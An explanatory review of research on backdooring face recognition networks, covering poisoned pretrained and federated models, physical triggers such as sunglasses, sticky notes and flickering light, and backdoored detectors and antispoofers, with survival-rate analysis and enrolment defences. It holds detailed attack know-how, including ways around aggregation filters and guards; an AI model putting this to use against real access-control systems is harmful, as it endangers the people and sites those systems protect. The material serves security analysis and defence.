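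Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled pictures, but a supplier can backdoor them in much the same way. In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues trained a clean face network further so that faces with the trigger got embeddings close to those of a few reference pictures. Other terms in the loss kept the embeddings of ordinary faces where they had been. One more term made the triggered embeddings unstable when noise was added to the picture, to evade a family of detectors that a later section covers.

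The customer then froze this network and trained a small classifier on clean, labelled faces. Digitally thickened eyebrows, used as the trigger, made the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer for 97.5% to 99.9% of faces in six tests of race, emotion and age recognition. Red lips and glasses also worked more than 96% of the time in the race test, while a digital beard worked 81.9% of the time. The backdoor barely affected accuracy on ordinary faces in most cases, but accuracy fell by six percentage points in one emotion test.

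Only one of the FIDA experiments involved recognising individuals. In that experiment, which used about 90 people from VGGFace2, the network searched a gallery for the person in a photograph.

| Network | Right person ranked first, no trigger | Target group ranked first, with trigger | Target group in top five, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 50.88% | 11.67% | 48.67% |
| Backdoored | 43.88% | 55.83% | 93.50% |

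The attacker targeted a group of people, so the last two columns count a match with any member as a success. They show that the trigger affects face searches, but not that Tom could use it to match Maria. Even the clean network found the right person among 90 people only about half the time, which is far too unreliable to control a door.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies backbones, general-purpose image networks that customers adapt by prompt learning. The customer leaves all the weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels, which is added to every picture to adapt the network to the new task. To plant the backdoor, the attacker alternates between training such a border, as the customer later will, and adjusting the network so that it assigns pictures with both the border and the trigger to the attacker's chosen category.

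With a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered pictures, compared with 12.44% for a clean network. When Yang and colleagues added the trigger without a border, the backdoored networks behaved like clean ones. A customer who tests a downloaded network for backdoors before adapting it could therefore miss this one. The network's accuracy on its original task did fall, though, from 76.15% to 72.03%.

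The main tasks in *BadBone* were classifying objects, house numbers and satellite images, and none of its tests involved identity recognition. Faces appeared only in a side test, in which the attacker prepared the backdoor on a gender classification task and the customer then adapted the network to CIFAR-10. The trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but the network's accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten categories. The attacker evidently needs a fair idea of what the customer will do with the network. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The attack poses little direct risk to a door like Maria's, whose extractor compares faces without any such border.

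### One dishonest participant in federated training

Federated training lets organisations train a face network together without sharing photographs of their staff or customers. *Federated Learning for Secure and Privacy-Preserving Facial Recognition* (Muhammed, Marcos and Gonçalves, 2026) reviews about 20 such methods and names Europe's data protection law as one reason to use them.

In each round, a server sends the current weights $G$ to $n$ participants. Participant $i$ trains the network on its own pictures and returns new weights $L_i$. In the simplest version, the server averages the changes:

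$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - G).$$

Suppose Tom is one of ten participants. He adds a trigger to some of his pictures, gives them a false label, trains as usual and returns the weights. Averaging reduces his change to a tenth of its size, but he can repeat it in every round. The honest participants have no pictures with the trigger, so their training doesn't directly teach the network to ignore it, though its effect may gradually weaken.

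Tom can also exaggerate his change. If he multiplies it by ten and the honest changes are small, the average moves the shared weights almost all the way to his own backdoored version. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) recounts earlier research showing that this kind of model replacement can plant an effective backdoor without harming normal accuracy. A server can discard changes that differ too much from the others, so attackers add a term to their loss that keeps their weights close to the shared ones.

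Herath and colleagues used federated training to find out whether the colour of a trigger matters. Each of the ten participants had 1,000 pictures, and the two malicious ones each added a trigger to 300 of theirs, so about 6% of all the training pictures were poisoned. The network sorted celebrity photographs into four hair colours and did not identify the people in them. The triggers were black or white masks and sunglasses, added to the faces with an image-editing program.

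The table gives the attack success rates. For the last two columns, the server used MultiKrum, a filter that keeps the changes most like one another, and the attackers used a stronger method designed to get past such filters.

| Trigger | False hair colour | Black trigger | White trigger | Black, with filter | White, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | Blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
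| Mask | Black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

White triggers always worked better for turning black hair into blond, and black triggers for turning blond hair into black. Herath and colleagues estimate that matching the colours typically gains about 3% to 7%. The largest gap in the table, for masks with the filter, is less reliable because the black mask's results varied greatly between runs.

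A likely explanation is that the network already responds to a white mask a little as it does to blond hair, so the backdoor has less to change. Identities have no single colour to match, but a trigger that resembles something the target often wears may have a similar advantage. This probably happened with one target in the clean-label experiments of Dao and colleagues.

The filter didn't stop the attacks, and the experiment doesn't show how much it weakened them, because the attackers changed their method at the same time. Two malicious participants out of ten is also a large share, which may be realistic for a small group of companies but not for a network trained on thousands of phones.

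In some of the systems that Muhammed and colleagues review, each phone holds only its owner's face. A dishonest owner could still add pictures of many people with the same trigger and label them all with the owner's name. Le Roux and colleagues used this kind of poison to create All-to-One backdoors, but the backdoors disappeared when the poison rate fell from 0.05% to 0.01%. The poison from a single phone among thousands might well fall below that level, so an attacker would probably have to pose as many participants at once. Muhammed and colleagues describe one defence against such fake participants. Its developers tested it on VGGFace2 faces and found that it blocked most targeted poisoning.

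## Triggers that work in front of a camera

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the trigger straight into an image file. Tom can't do that at Maria's door. He has to wear or hold up a real object, and the lighting, the camera and several processing steps change how it looks before the image reaches the network.

### From an object to pixels

Le Roux and colleagues attacked extractors with a 15-by-15-pixel patch of random colours. Alignment places the eyes about 45 pixels apart, and adults' pupils are about 63 mm apart, so each pixel of the aligned face covers about 1.4 mm. A real version of the patch would be a sticker 21 mm wide with 225 coloured cells. If the wearer stands so far from the camera that their eyes are only 22 pixels apart in its image, each camera pixel covers about four cells and averages their colours. Alignment then enlarges the face to the usual size but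 can't recover the lost colours, so the network receives a blurrier, duller patch than the one in its training pictures.

Besides distance, several things can alter or remove a trigger before it reaches the extractor. When the wearer turns his head, a sticker looks narrower, and alignment doesn't correct this because it only moves, rotates and scales the flat picture. A warm lamp shifts all the colours. The sensor adds noise in dim light, and movement adds blur. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each. Cropping removes everything outside a square about 16 cm wide that ends near the chin, so a necklace would never reach the extractor.

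A backdoor trained on identical copies of a trigger may respond only to those exact pixels, because the training never rewarded it for responding to a dimmer or tilted version. An attacker can instead train on many versions, an approach called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\phi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\phi(t)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\phi$ is a random change in angle, size or lighting, $x\oplus\phi(t)$ is a face with the changed trigger, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over faces and changes. A network trained to accept many versions of a trigger may also accept similar-looking objects, which is a drawback for the attacker.

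### Real glasses on five people

Chen and colleagues ran an early camera test in 2017. They photographed five friends from five angles, first in black sunglasses and then in red-framed reading glasses, which gave 50 photographs. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 faces with the glasses added digitally. The network therefore never trained on the tested person's face.

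The results depended heavily on the wearer. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for two of the five people to succeed in every photograph, while the other three failed in at least one photograph even with 200. The attack was harder with the reading glasses, as it was in the digital tests. With 80 poisoned images, each person succeeded in at least 20% of their photographs. Some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

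Results for the same wearer also varied by network, so there is no simple rule about whose face suits the attack. Wearing the reading glasses, Person 5 reached 100% on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images but did not reach it on DeepID with 200.

Each percentage comes from five photographs, so 20% means that one photograph worked. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 48% to 100% for five successes out of five, and about 1% to 72% for one out of five. Chen and colleagues conclude that each person has at least one angle that works. That would be enough for Tom if he can find the angle and repeat it, but a single photograph doesn't show that he can.

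### Seven objects on ten volunteers

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects that served as triggers. Of the 3,205 images, 2,670 show a trigger. The researchers then retrained the last two layers of three face networks to recognize the ten people. Poisoned images made up 25% of the training set, or roughly 140 pictures.

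The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over all ten possible targets, with accuracy on ordinary pictures in brackets. The clean networks were 99% to 100% accurate.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
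| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, partly because the test was easier. The network had to tell only ten people apart, and it had already trained on the same volunteers wearing the same objects. The poison rate was also thousands of times higher. When the attacker could add pictures of only ten people to a training set of 75, the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape, but stayed at 97% or above for the sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos.

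Blur, noise and heavy compression did little to stop attacks that used the larger objects. The sunglasses and the bandana often still triggered the backdoor when the picture was so poor that the network had trouble recognising ordinary faces, so a poor camera does not protect against a large trigger. Wenger and colleagues describe a further test in the *Supplementary Materials for "Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World"* (2021). Some of the volunteers wore the bandana in new phone videos shot in a different setting, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces extracted from those videos.

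An attacker may not need to photograph anyone to prepare the poisoned training images. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and the real objects activated the backdoor about as often as the digital ones. Chen and colleagues had earlier needed both real and edited pictures for one version of their attack, in which the edited-in glasses were faint.

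### Where the object sits

Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' failure to their position. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, the attack's success rate rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the success rate fell from 99% to 81%. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network's answer showed that it relied mainly on the centre of the face.

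On DenseNet, moving the bandana to the neck lowered its success rate only from 98% to 95%, and moving the sunglasses there raised theirs from 95% to 100%. But accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped to 64% with the bandana and 82% with the sunglasses. The supplement suggests that the network couldn't use the misplaced object well and linked other features of the poisoned faces to the target's name. It then gave that name to many people with no trigger. Some of the apparent successes were probably due to this wider error rather than the trigger. An operator would also notice a network that so often misidentified staff as the target.

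### Accidental triggers

Ordinary objects are easy to carry past a guard, but similar objects worn by other people can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues tested 26 everyday accessories, including scarves, masks and hats. More than half of them activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it.

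The cause was the training data. Three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary pictures, so the networks had learned that glasses alone don't identify the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

Chen and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never triggered the backdoor, while Raj and colleagues could usually find a similar accessory that did. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues' training set of 1,283 people presumably included many who wore glasses. They also tried only a few wrong pairs, whereas Raj and colleagues searched for the best match.

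### How exact the trigger has to be

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) gradually changed a trigger to find out when it stopped working. They used an existing backdoored version of VGG-Face, whose trigger was a square pattern that earlier researchers had computed for the network. The unchanged trigger worked on 89% of pictures of people the network was trained to recognize and on nearly all pictures of other people.

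Moving the square or covering part of it lowered the success rate the most. Shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did, as one would expect if fine detail matters. Changing its sharpness made almost no difference, and skipping the final JPEG compression typically changed the rate by no more than one percentage point. The success rate stayed at 50% or higher for every change too small for a person to see. Tom therefore has some room for error, but he has to get the position and size roughly right and avoid covering the pattern with his fingers.

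The backdoor worked best when the square didn't overlap the face, which seems to contradict the result with the earrings. But the faces that didn't overlap it were small in the picture, and even the clean network recognised them poorly. The backdoored network tended to output the target's name when its confidence was low. Unlike the shop-bought earrings, this trigger was also designed for the network.

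For the camera test, eight volunteers held a printed copy of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square succeeded about as often as the digital one in the same positions, but the network was generally less confident, by an amount that varied from person to person. A system that accepts only confident answers might therefore reject some of these attempts. The volunteers could also see themselves on a screen and line up the square with a red frame, which Tom wouldn't be able to do at a door.

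### Light, expressions and makeup

A trigger doesn't have to be an object. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used a lamp that flickers hundreds of times a second. People can't see flicker much above 70 times a second, but many phone cameras and webcams have a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture one line at a time. The brightness of a line that starts at time $t_i$ depends on the total light during its exposure time $t_e$:

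$$Q_i \propto \int_{t_i}^{t_i+t_e} I(t)\,dt$$

where $I(t)$ is the light's intensity. Lines that catch more of the lamp's "on" periods come out brighter, so the face has stripes across it that nobody in the room can see. If the exposure lasts exactly a whole number of flicker cycles, every line gets the same amount of light and the stripes disappear. The camera sets the exposure, so a lamp tuned for one camera may fail with another.

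The lamp has to be on when Maria registers her face, and Tom later stands under the same kind of light. In simulations, up to 88% of attacks succeeded within three attempts, but in physical tests with two phones, at most 40% did. In one version of the attack, the stripes enter the training data when the operator retrains the network to add Maria. The other version leaves the network unaltered and is closer to the FIBA mask than to a backdoor, because the stripes only make the two pictures look alike.

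Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, used facial expressions as triggers, which, unlike accessories, can't be removed at a checkpoint. They trained a network to identify ten people from celebrity photographs already labelled by expression. When half of the training images were poisoned, a smile worked 90% of the time, a slightly open mouth 80%, raised eyebrows 70% and narrowed eyes 60%. These figures come from ten test pictures per expression, so each picture counts for ten percentage points. No one tested the expressions in front of a camera. A smile would also be a poor trigger at Maria's door, because any colleague who smiled might activate the backdoor by accident.

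Sarkar and colleagues also tried four filters from the photo app FaceApp. At a poison rate of 15%, success rates ranged from 68% for the makeup filter to 95% for the one that makes people look younger. This could matter for a website that checks uploaded profile pictures, because a user can edit the file first, but a person standing in front of a door camera can't apply a filter to their face.

A person could wear makeup as a trigger, but researchers have mainly tested it by editing photographs. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to transfer makeup from one photograph to another. At a poison rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on average about 96% of the time with 62 celebrities and 99.8% with 270. They refined the makeup by querying the network under attack, so the edited faces might contain subtle patterns that a makeup artist couldn't copy. But success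 was nearly as high without this refinement, at 95% and 99.7%, so visible colour may account for most of the attack's success. To test this, someone would have to wear the makeup in front of a camera.

### A sticky note on two different days

All these backdoor tests used networks with a fixed list of names. Le Roux and colleagues report camera tests of a complete open-set system in the 2026 version of their survey. They measured the survival rate, the share of triggered attempts that pass face detection, antispoofing and matching in turn.

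Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note held in the hand as one trigger. They photographed it 20 times from different angles and used the pictures to poison an extractor. The backdoor worked every time on edited images. They then took pictures of ten people with the note, nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures came from the same day and about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

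The lower figure is more realistic for an All-to-One attack, because Julia enrols with her note long before Tom arrives with his. If three attempts each had an independent 20% chance, Tom would get in about half the time. His actual chance is probably lower, because lighting that is wrong on the first attempt is likely to still be wrong on the third.

Both percentages are rough because the experiment had only ten people. The 50 pairs reuse the same faces, so they carry less information than 50 separate tests. If each person counted only once, 70% would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%, and 20% with a true rate between about 3% and 56%. The drop is more convincing than either figure because the same people used the same trigger on both days. Still, the experiment includes only one change of day, and the drop might be much smaller in a room with constant artificial light.

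The note also failed when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when someone crossed it out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The network evidently needed clean edges and a large area of plain beige.

Printed patterns for a backdoored detector worked better. The detector reports a face wherever it finds the pattern, so the system enrols the printout as if it were a person and later matches it with another copy. The attack's survival rate exceeded 95%, but Le Roux and colleagues don't say how many attempts this covers. A second kind of pattern, meant to make the detector misplace the eyes and mouth, worked intermittently, and they didn't compute a rate for it.

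### Whether a guard would stop the attack

The triggers with the best camera results would be hard to use in front of a guard. Guards routinely ask people like Tom to remove sunglasses and face coverings, and a traveller who holds a printed square next to their face would attract attention.

A guard may have no reason to question a trigger that looks ordinary, such as reading glasses, a strip of white tape that could pass for a plaster, or a small tattoo. Sarkar and colleagues point out that border officers ask travellers to remove hats and glasses but usually say nothing about facial movements. However, the most ordinary triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. Reading glasses worked less reliably than sunglasses, expressions remain untested in front of a camera, and common objects are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

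Many systems have no guard. Nobody watches when someone unlocks a phone, approves a payment or enters an office at night, so the software itself would have to reject the sunglasses. An All-to-One attack also has to get past whoever handles enrolment. A receptionist taking Julia's picture would probably ask why she is holding a sticky note next to her face, but nobody is there to question it if new staff enrol by sending a selfie from home.

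## How one backdoored network affects the whole recognition system

Most of the attacks so far targeted the extractor. An attacker could backdoor the detector or the antispoofer instead, but in each case the trigger also has to get past the other two networks.

### Backdoors in the detector

The detector in these experiments, RetinaFace, lays 16,800 overlapping boxes over the picture and computes 15 numbers for each. Four fit the box to a face, one gives the confidence that there is a face, and ten are the coordinates of the five landmarks. The software then discards boxes with low confidence and keeps the best of those that overlap.

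In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) planted one backdoor in the confidence score and another in the landmarks. To plant the first, they pasted a trigger into a random square of each poisoned picture and falsely annotated the square as a face, with five landmarks spaced evenly inside it. The printed patterns in the camera tests trigger this backdoor. It works even with a clean extractor, because the extractor only has to match two pictures of the same printout.

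For the second backdoor, they stamped the trigger on real faces, left the boxes unchanged and rotated the annotated landmarks by 30°. If Tom stands upright and the detector places his eyes on a 30° slope, alignment tilts his face by 30° to level them. The antispoofer and the extractor were trained on upright faces, so their response to a tilted one is hard to predict.

In *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, the first version of their *SoK* survey, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) report average success rates of up to 99.3% for false faces and 99.6% for shifted landmarks. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images, and the detectors did not get worse at finding ordinary faces. The test for landmarks is lenient because it counts any prediction closer to the rotated landmarks than to the true ones, so a tilt of slightly more than 15° would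 count as a success.

### Backdoors in the antispoofer

An antispoofer has only two classes, so the closed-set method from 2017 works on it almost unchanged. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to fake faces and labelled those faces "live", at a poison rate of 10%. When they tested the antispoofers separately from the rest of the system, all four triggers worked essentially every time.

A reviewer could spot those poisoned images, since they show obvious fakes labelled as live. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, tried to avoid this by poisoning only live faces and keeping their labels. They chose one picture of a face on a screen as the trigger. A second network then altered live faces so that a face recognition network would extract features like those of the trigger picture, while the faces looked almost the same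 to a person. After training on them, the antispoofer was supposed to accept the trigger picture as live. (*Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024) had already applied clean-label poisoning to the related task of detecting digitally forged faces.)

The table shows the main results for this method. The error rate is the average of the share of live faces rejected and the share of fakes accepted for the type of fake that is accepted most often.

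| Dataset | Antispoofer | Injection rate | Error before | Error after | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiW, 165 people | STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, 165 people | PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, 55 people | PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43.3% |

The method replaces only live faces, so an injection rate of 80% presumably means 80% of the live faces. An attacker who controls that many pictures more or less controls the data collection. Even at that rate, the attack failed more than half the time on OULU-NPU. The results mainly support the conclusion that someone who supplies most of an antispoofer's live faces can plant a backdoor that a reviewer is unlikely to see. This is narrower than the claim by Iwamatsu and colleagues that the threat is realistic.

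### Multiplying the steps

To measure a backdoor's effect on a complete system, Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines. They tested 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored network in each pipeline, for a total of 476 combinations. The test pictures showed 256 people. All the faces were live, except in tests of a backdoored antispoofer, which used fake faces.

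The survival rate is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times A \times M$$

$D$ is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, which is close to the share of them it finds. $A$ is the share of triggered faces that the antispoofer accepts as live. $M$ is the share of pairs of triggered pictures of different people that the extractor matches, so it measures an All-to-One attack.

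Two attacks on the same pipeline show how much the middle factor matters. The first uses a faint wave pattern across the face to activate a landmark backdoor in the detector, and the second uses a small patch to activate a backdoor in the extractor.

$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 = 0.934 \qquad\qquad 0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 = 0.198$$

The patch backdoor works almost perfectly on faces that reach the extractor, but the antispoofer rejects four out of five triggered faces before then. It was trained to detect signs of paper and screens, not triggers, but a patch pasted on a live face may look similar.

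The formula counts detection and antispoofing only once, for Tom's picture. If Julia's enrolment picture has to pass the same checks, the chance that both pictures get through on the first attempt is about $0.990^2 \times 0.205^2 \times 0.978$, or 4%. Julia could probably keep trying until a picture was accepted, so counting them once is reasonable for a system that allows retries.

Results also depend heavily on the antispoofer. The landmark attack had a 93.4% survival rate against a pipeline with an antispoofer called AENet. When MobileNetV2 replaced AENet, the rate fell to 0.9%, because MobileNetV2 accepted only 1.6% of the tilted faces. But MobileNetV2 also accepted fewer ordinary live faces, 85.4% compared with AENet's 96.0%. It did not help against false faces made with the wave, which survived 73.5% of the time in the same pipeline.

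The next table gives averages over the pipelines.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector, false face | Patch | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |
| Detector, false face | Wave | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 99.5% | 17.7% | 50.5% | 8.9% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 97.1% | 49.4% | 76.1% | 36.5% |
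| Antispoofer | Patch | 99.4% | 57.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Antispoofer | Glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Antispoofer | Wave | 96.3% | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Extractor, one false name | Patch | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Extractor, one false name | Wave | 96.3% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the extractor may not be the best target, since a detector backdoored with the wave gave the highest survival rate in 16 of the 20 pipelines. They also point out that nobody could easily produce the wave in real life. The patch rows are therefore more relevant to Maria's door, and in those rows the false-face and extractor backdoors are about equally effective.

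### A photograph of Maria

The low figure for the antispoofer with a patch is misleading. The survival rate counts only matches between different people, and an antispoofer backdoor doesn't make the extractor confuse them. Tom would use the backdoor to pass off a photograph of Maria containing the trigger as live. The extractor would then correctly match the photograph with Maria's enrolment, so Tom would need neither an accomplice nor a second backdoor.

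With AENet, the detector found 97.0% of fake faces that carried the glasses trigger, and the backdoored antispoofer accepted 86.6% of those, so about 84% reached the extractor. The number that would match Maria depends on how well the extractor recognises her with the glasses covering her eyes. A patch near the edge of the face would hide less of her, but only about 42% of fakes with the patch reached the extractor.

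Triggers also weakened before they reached the antispoofer. TrojanNN, a finely optimised pattern, worked every time when the antispoofer was tested alone. In the pipelines, the antispoofers accepted 14.5% of fakes with this pattern, only about two percentage points more than without it. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment destroyed the pattern's fine detail.

### What the backdoor itself adds

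The wave makes people look alike even to a clean extractor, so part of its success may not come from a backdoor. The system study allows a rough check, because when the antispoofer is the backdoored network, a clean extractor still compares triggered faces. The table shows those results beside the ones for backdoored extractors, all with the same detector and AENet. Each figure is the share of different-person pairs that the extractor matched.

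| Extractor | No trigger | Wave, clean extractor | Wave, backdoored | Patch, clean extractor | Patch, backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4% | 66.6% | 96.1% | 4.6% | 97.5% |
| IRSE50 | 1% | 21.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 95.6% |
| MobileFaceNet | 4% | 89.6% | 95.3% | 2.9% | 97.8% |
| ResNet50 | 2% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| RobFaceNet | 14% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 11.5% | 97.9% |

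The backdoor accounts for practically the whole effect of the patch. Its contribution to the wave's effect ranges from about 31 percentage points with ResNet50 to almost nothing with RobFaceNet. Using the clean MobileFaceNet's match rate, the wave's survival rate in a system with no backdoor would be roughly 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.896, or 67%. Backdooring the extractor raises it to 71%. The same calculation for the patch gives 0.6% without a backdoor and 19.8% with one.

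The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks used triggers of different sizes, and the clean extractors compared fakes while the backdoored ones compared live faces. The difference in pictures probably matters little, since the extractors matched ordinary pairs about equally often in both sets. Trigger size may matter more. The glasses, which cover the eyes, made clean extractors match between 24% and 80% of pairs, so a larger patch might have had some effect on a clean extractor too.

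Landmark backdoors can produce more matches than the trigger pattern does alone. With the patch as the trigger, four clean extractors matched 30% to 91% of pairs when the detector had tilted the faces, and 0.5% to 11.5% when it hadn't. An extractor that has never trained on tilted faces evidently has trouble telling them apart. In the 93.4% attack, though, the tilt can't account for many of the matches, since MobileFaceNet matched 89.6% of pairs with the wave alone.

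### How good the test system was without triggers

The clean AENet almost certainly accepted 96.0% of live faces and wrongly rejected 4.0%, although the tables in the 2026 version label the 96.0% as its false rejection rate. A false rejection rate that high would make the system unusable, because it would turn away 24 out of 25 legitimate users. The 2025 version labels the same column as an acceptance rate and describes the numbers that way in its text. The figure for AENet also drops to between 7.9% and 21.0% when the test pictures are fakes, as an acceptance rate should.

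The extractor's column is mislabeled in the same way. It shows 99.6% for one extractor that Le Roux and colleagues describe as matching every pair of faces, so the column must contain false match rates.

This column shows a weakness in the test, which used a loose match threshold. Without a trigger, the clean extractors matched between 0.7% and 14.0% of different-person pairs, and about 5% on average. A door set to allow one false match in 10,000 would be about 500 times stricter. A stricter threshold would probably remove many of the matches that the wave causes on clean extractors. It might also lower the rates for backdoored extractors, but the size of the drop would depend on how far above the threshold the triggered pairs scored.

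The extractor that matched practically any two people once installed in a pipeline was a GhostFaceNetV2 trained on patched faces with shuffled names. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the grey padding from alignment had accidentally become a trigger. The extractor's accuracy on LFW was a normal 98.9%, so an operator who tested only on LFW would have missed the problem. Testing on IJB-B would have exposed it, because at a false match rate of one in 10,000 the extractor missed 99.8% of same-person pairs there, compared with 30.7% for the clean version.

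### Adding a check on picture quality

Some systems, especially those that follow passport standards, include another network that rejects blurred or badly lit faces. Le Roux and colleagues reported a higher survival rate for the patch on the extractor with such a check (51.3%) than without it (19.8%), although one might expect the check to reject faces with triggers too.

An extra filter can only remove attempts, so adding one can't have raised the survival rate above 19.8%. Something else in the set-up must have changed as well, perhaps the antispoofer or the test pictures. More than half of the attempts survived every step, which suggests that many patched faces pass a quality check. The result can't show whether adding the check to an existing system would make it safer.

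### Tampering only with the enrolment

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* argues that FIBA, the mask attack on clean extractors, works because extractors rely on a few parts of the face, especially the eyes and nose. When the researchers covered these areas in pictures of different people, the embeddings moved closer together. FIBA covers the area around the eyes with a computed pattern that moves the embeddings even closer.

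The researchers isolated the effect of Julia's enrolment by comparing two versions of the attack. In one, both Julia and Tom wore the pattern. In the other, only Tom did, and the researchers recomputed the pattern to make him resemble Julia's ordinary picture. They tested both versions on CALFW, a set of faces photographed at different ages, using five extractors that the attacker had no access to. The attack succeeded 0.2% to 13.7% of the time when Julia had enrolled normally and 96% to 99% when she had enrolled with the pattern.

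The results varied much more against commercial services. The researchers tested each service with 25 pairings of five accomplices and five attackers, who wore printed patterns in front of a camera both at enrolment and later. The services from ArcSoft and Face++ each accepted 24 of the 25 pairings, while Alibaba's accepted 14, Tencent's 8 and Huawei's 2. The attack on ArcSoft's service worked more than 95% of the time even in very dim or very bright light, so it seems less sensitive to lighting than the sticky note.

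Three access-control devices with liveness checks accepted 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 attackers, who had up to three chances to adjust the pattern. (The paper gives the first as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) When the attackers also wore surgical masks, which the vendors say the devices support, all three devices accepted every attacker. The mask hides most of the face that the pattern leaves visible, so the pattern determines the match. These were small tests of products from 2024 or earlier, and the vendors may have changed them since.

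In the pipelines of Le Roux and colleagues, the antispoofers stopped about three quarters of the faces with FIBA patterns. The average survival rate was 24.3%, compared with 19.7% for the small patch with a backdoored extractor. They also trained a backdoored MobileFaceNet whose trigger was a mask modelled on FIBA's. In a pipeline with the MobileNetV2 antispoofer, this network matched 98.8% of pairs, while the clean MobileFaceNet matched 98.1% with FIBA itself. If Tom and Julia are willing to wear a large pattern over their eyes, tampering with the training gives them almost no advantage.

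### What control of enrolment is worth

Every All-to-One attack depends on Julia's enrolment, so an operator who controls enrolment can block them all without knowing which network, if any, has a backdoor.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* surveyed 80 people, 73 of whom had used face recognition, and found that supervision was rare both during and after enrolment. Some systems let people upload a new picture through an app whenever their appearance changes. The paper recommends checking new pictures for quality, for patches and for signs that they show a live person, and asking people to remove surgical masks.

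A simpler check is for a receptionist to ask Julia to take off her glasses and anything else on her face, then take a second picture. If the first picture was taken with the trigger, the second should fail to match it, because the stored record represents the trigger more than Julia. Neither study tested this. False faces should be even easier to catch, because anyone looking at the stored picture would see a coloured square instead of a person.

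Changing the extractor has proved harder. FIBA retrained one to separate faces that share a computed trigger pattern. The similarity between faces with the trigger fell at first, but accuracy on ordinary faces also declined, and eventually the extractor could no longer tell people apart with or without the trigger.

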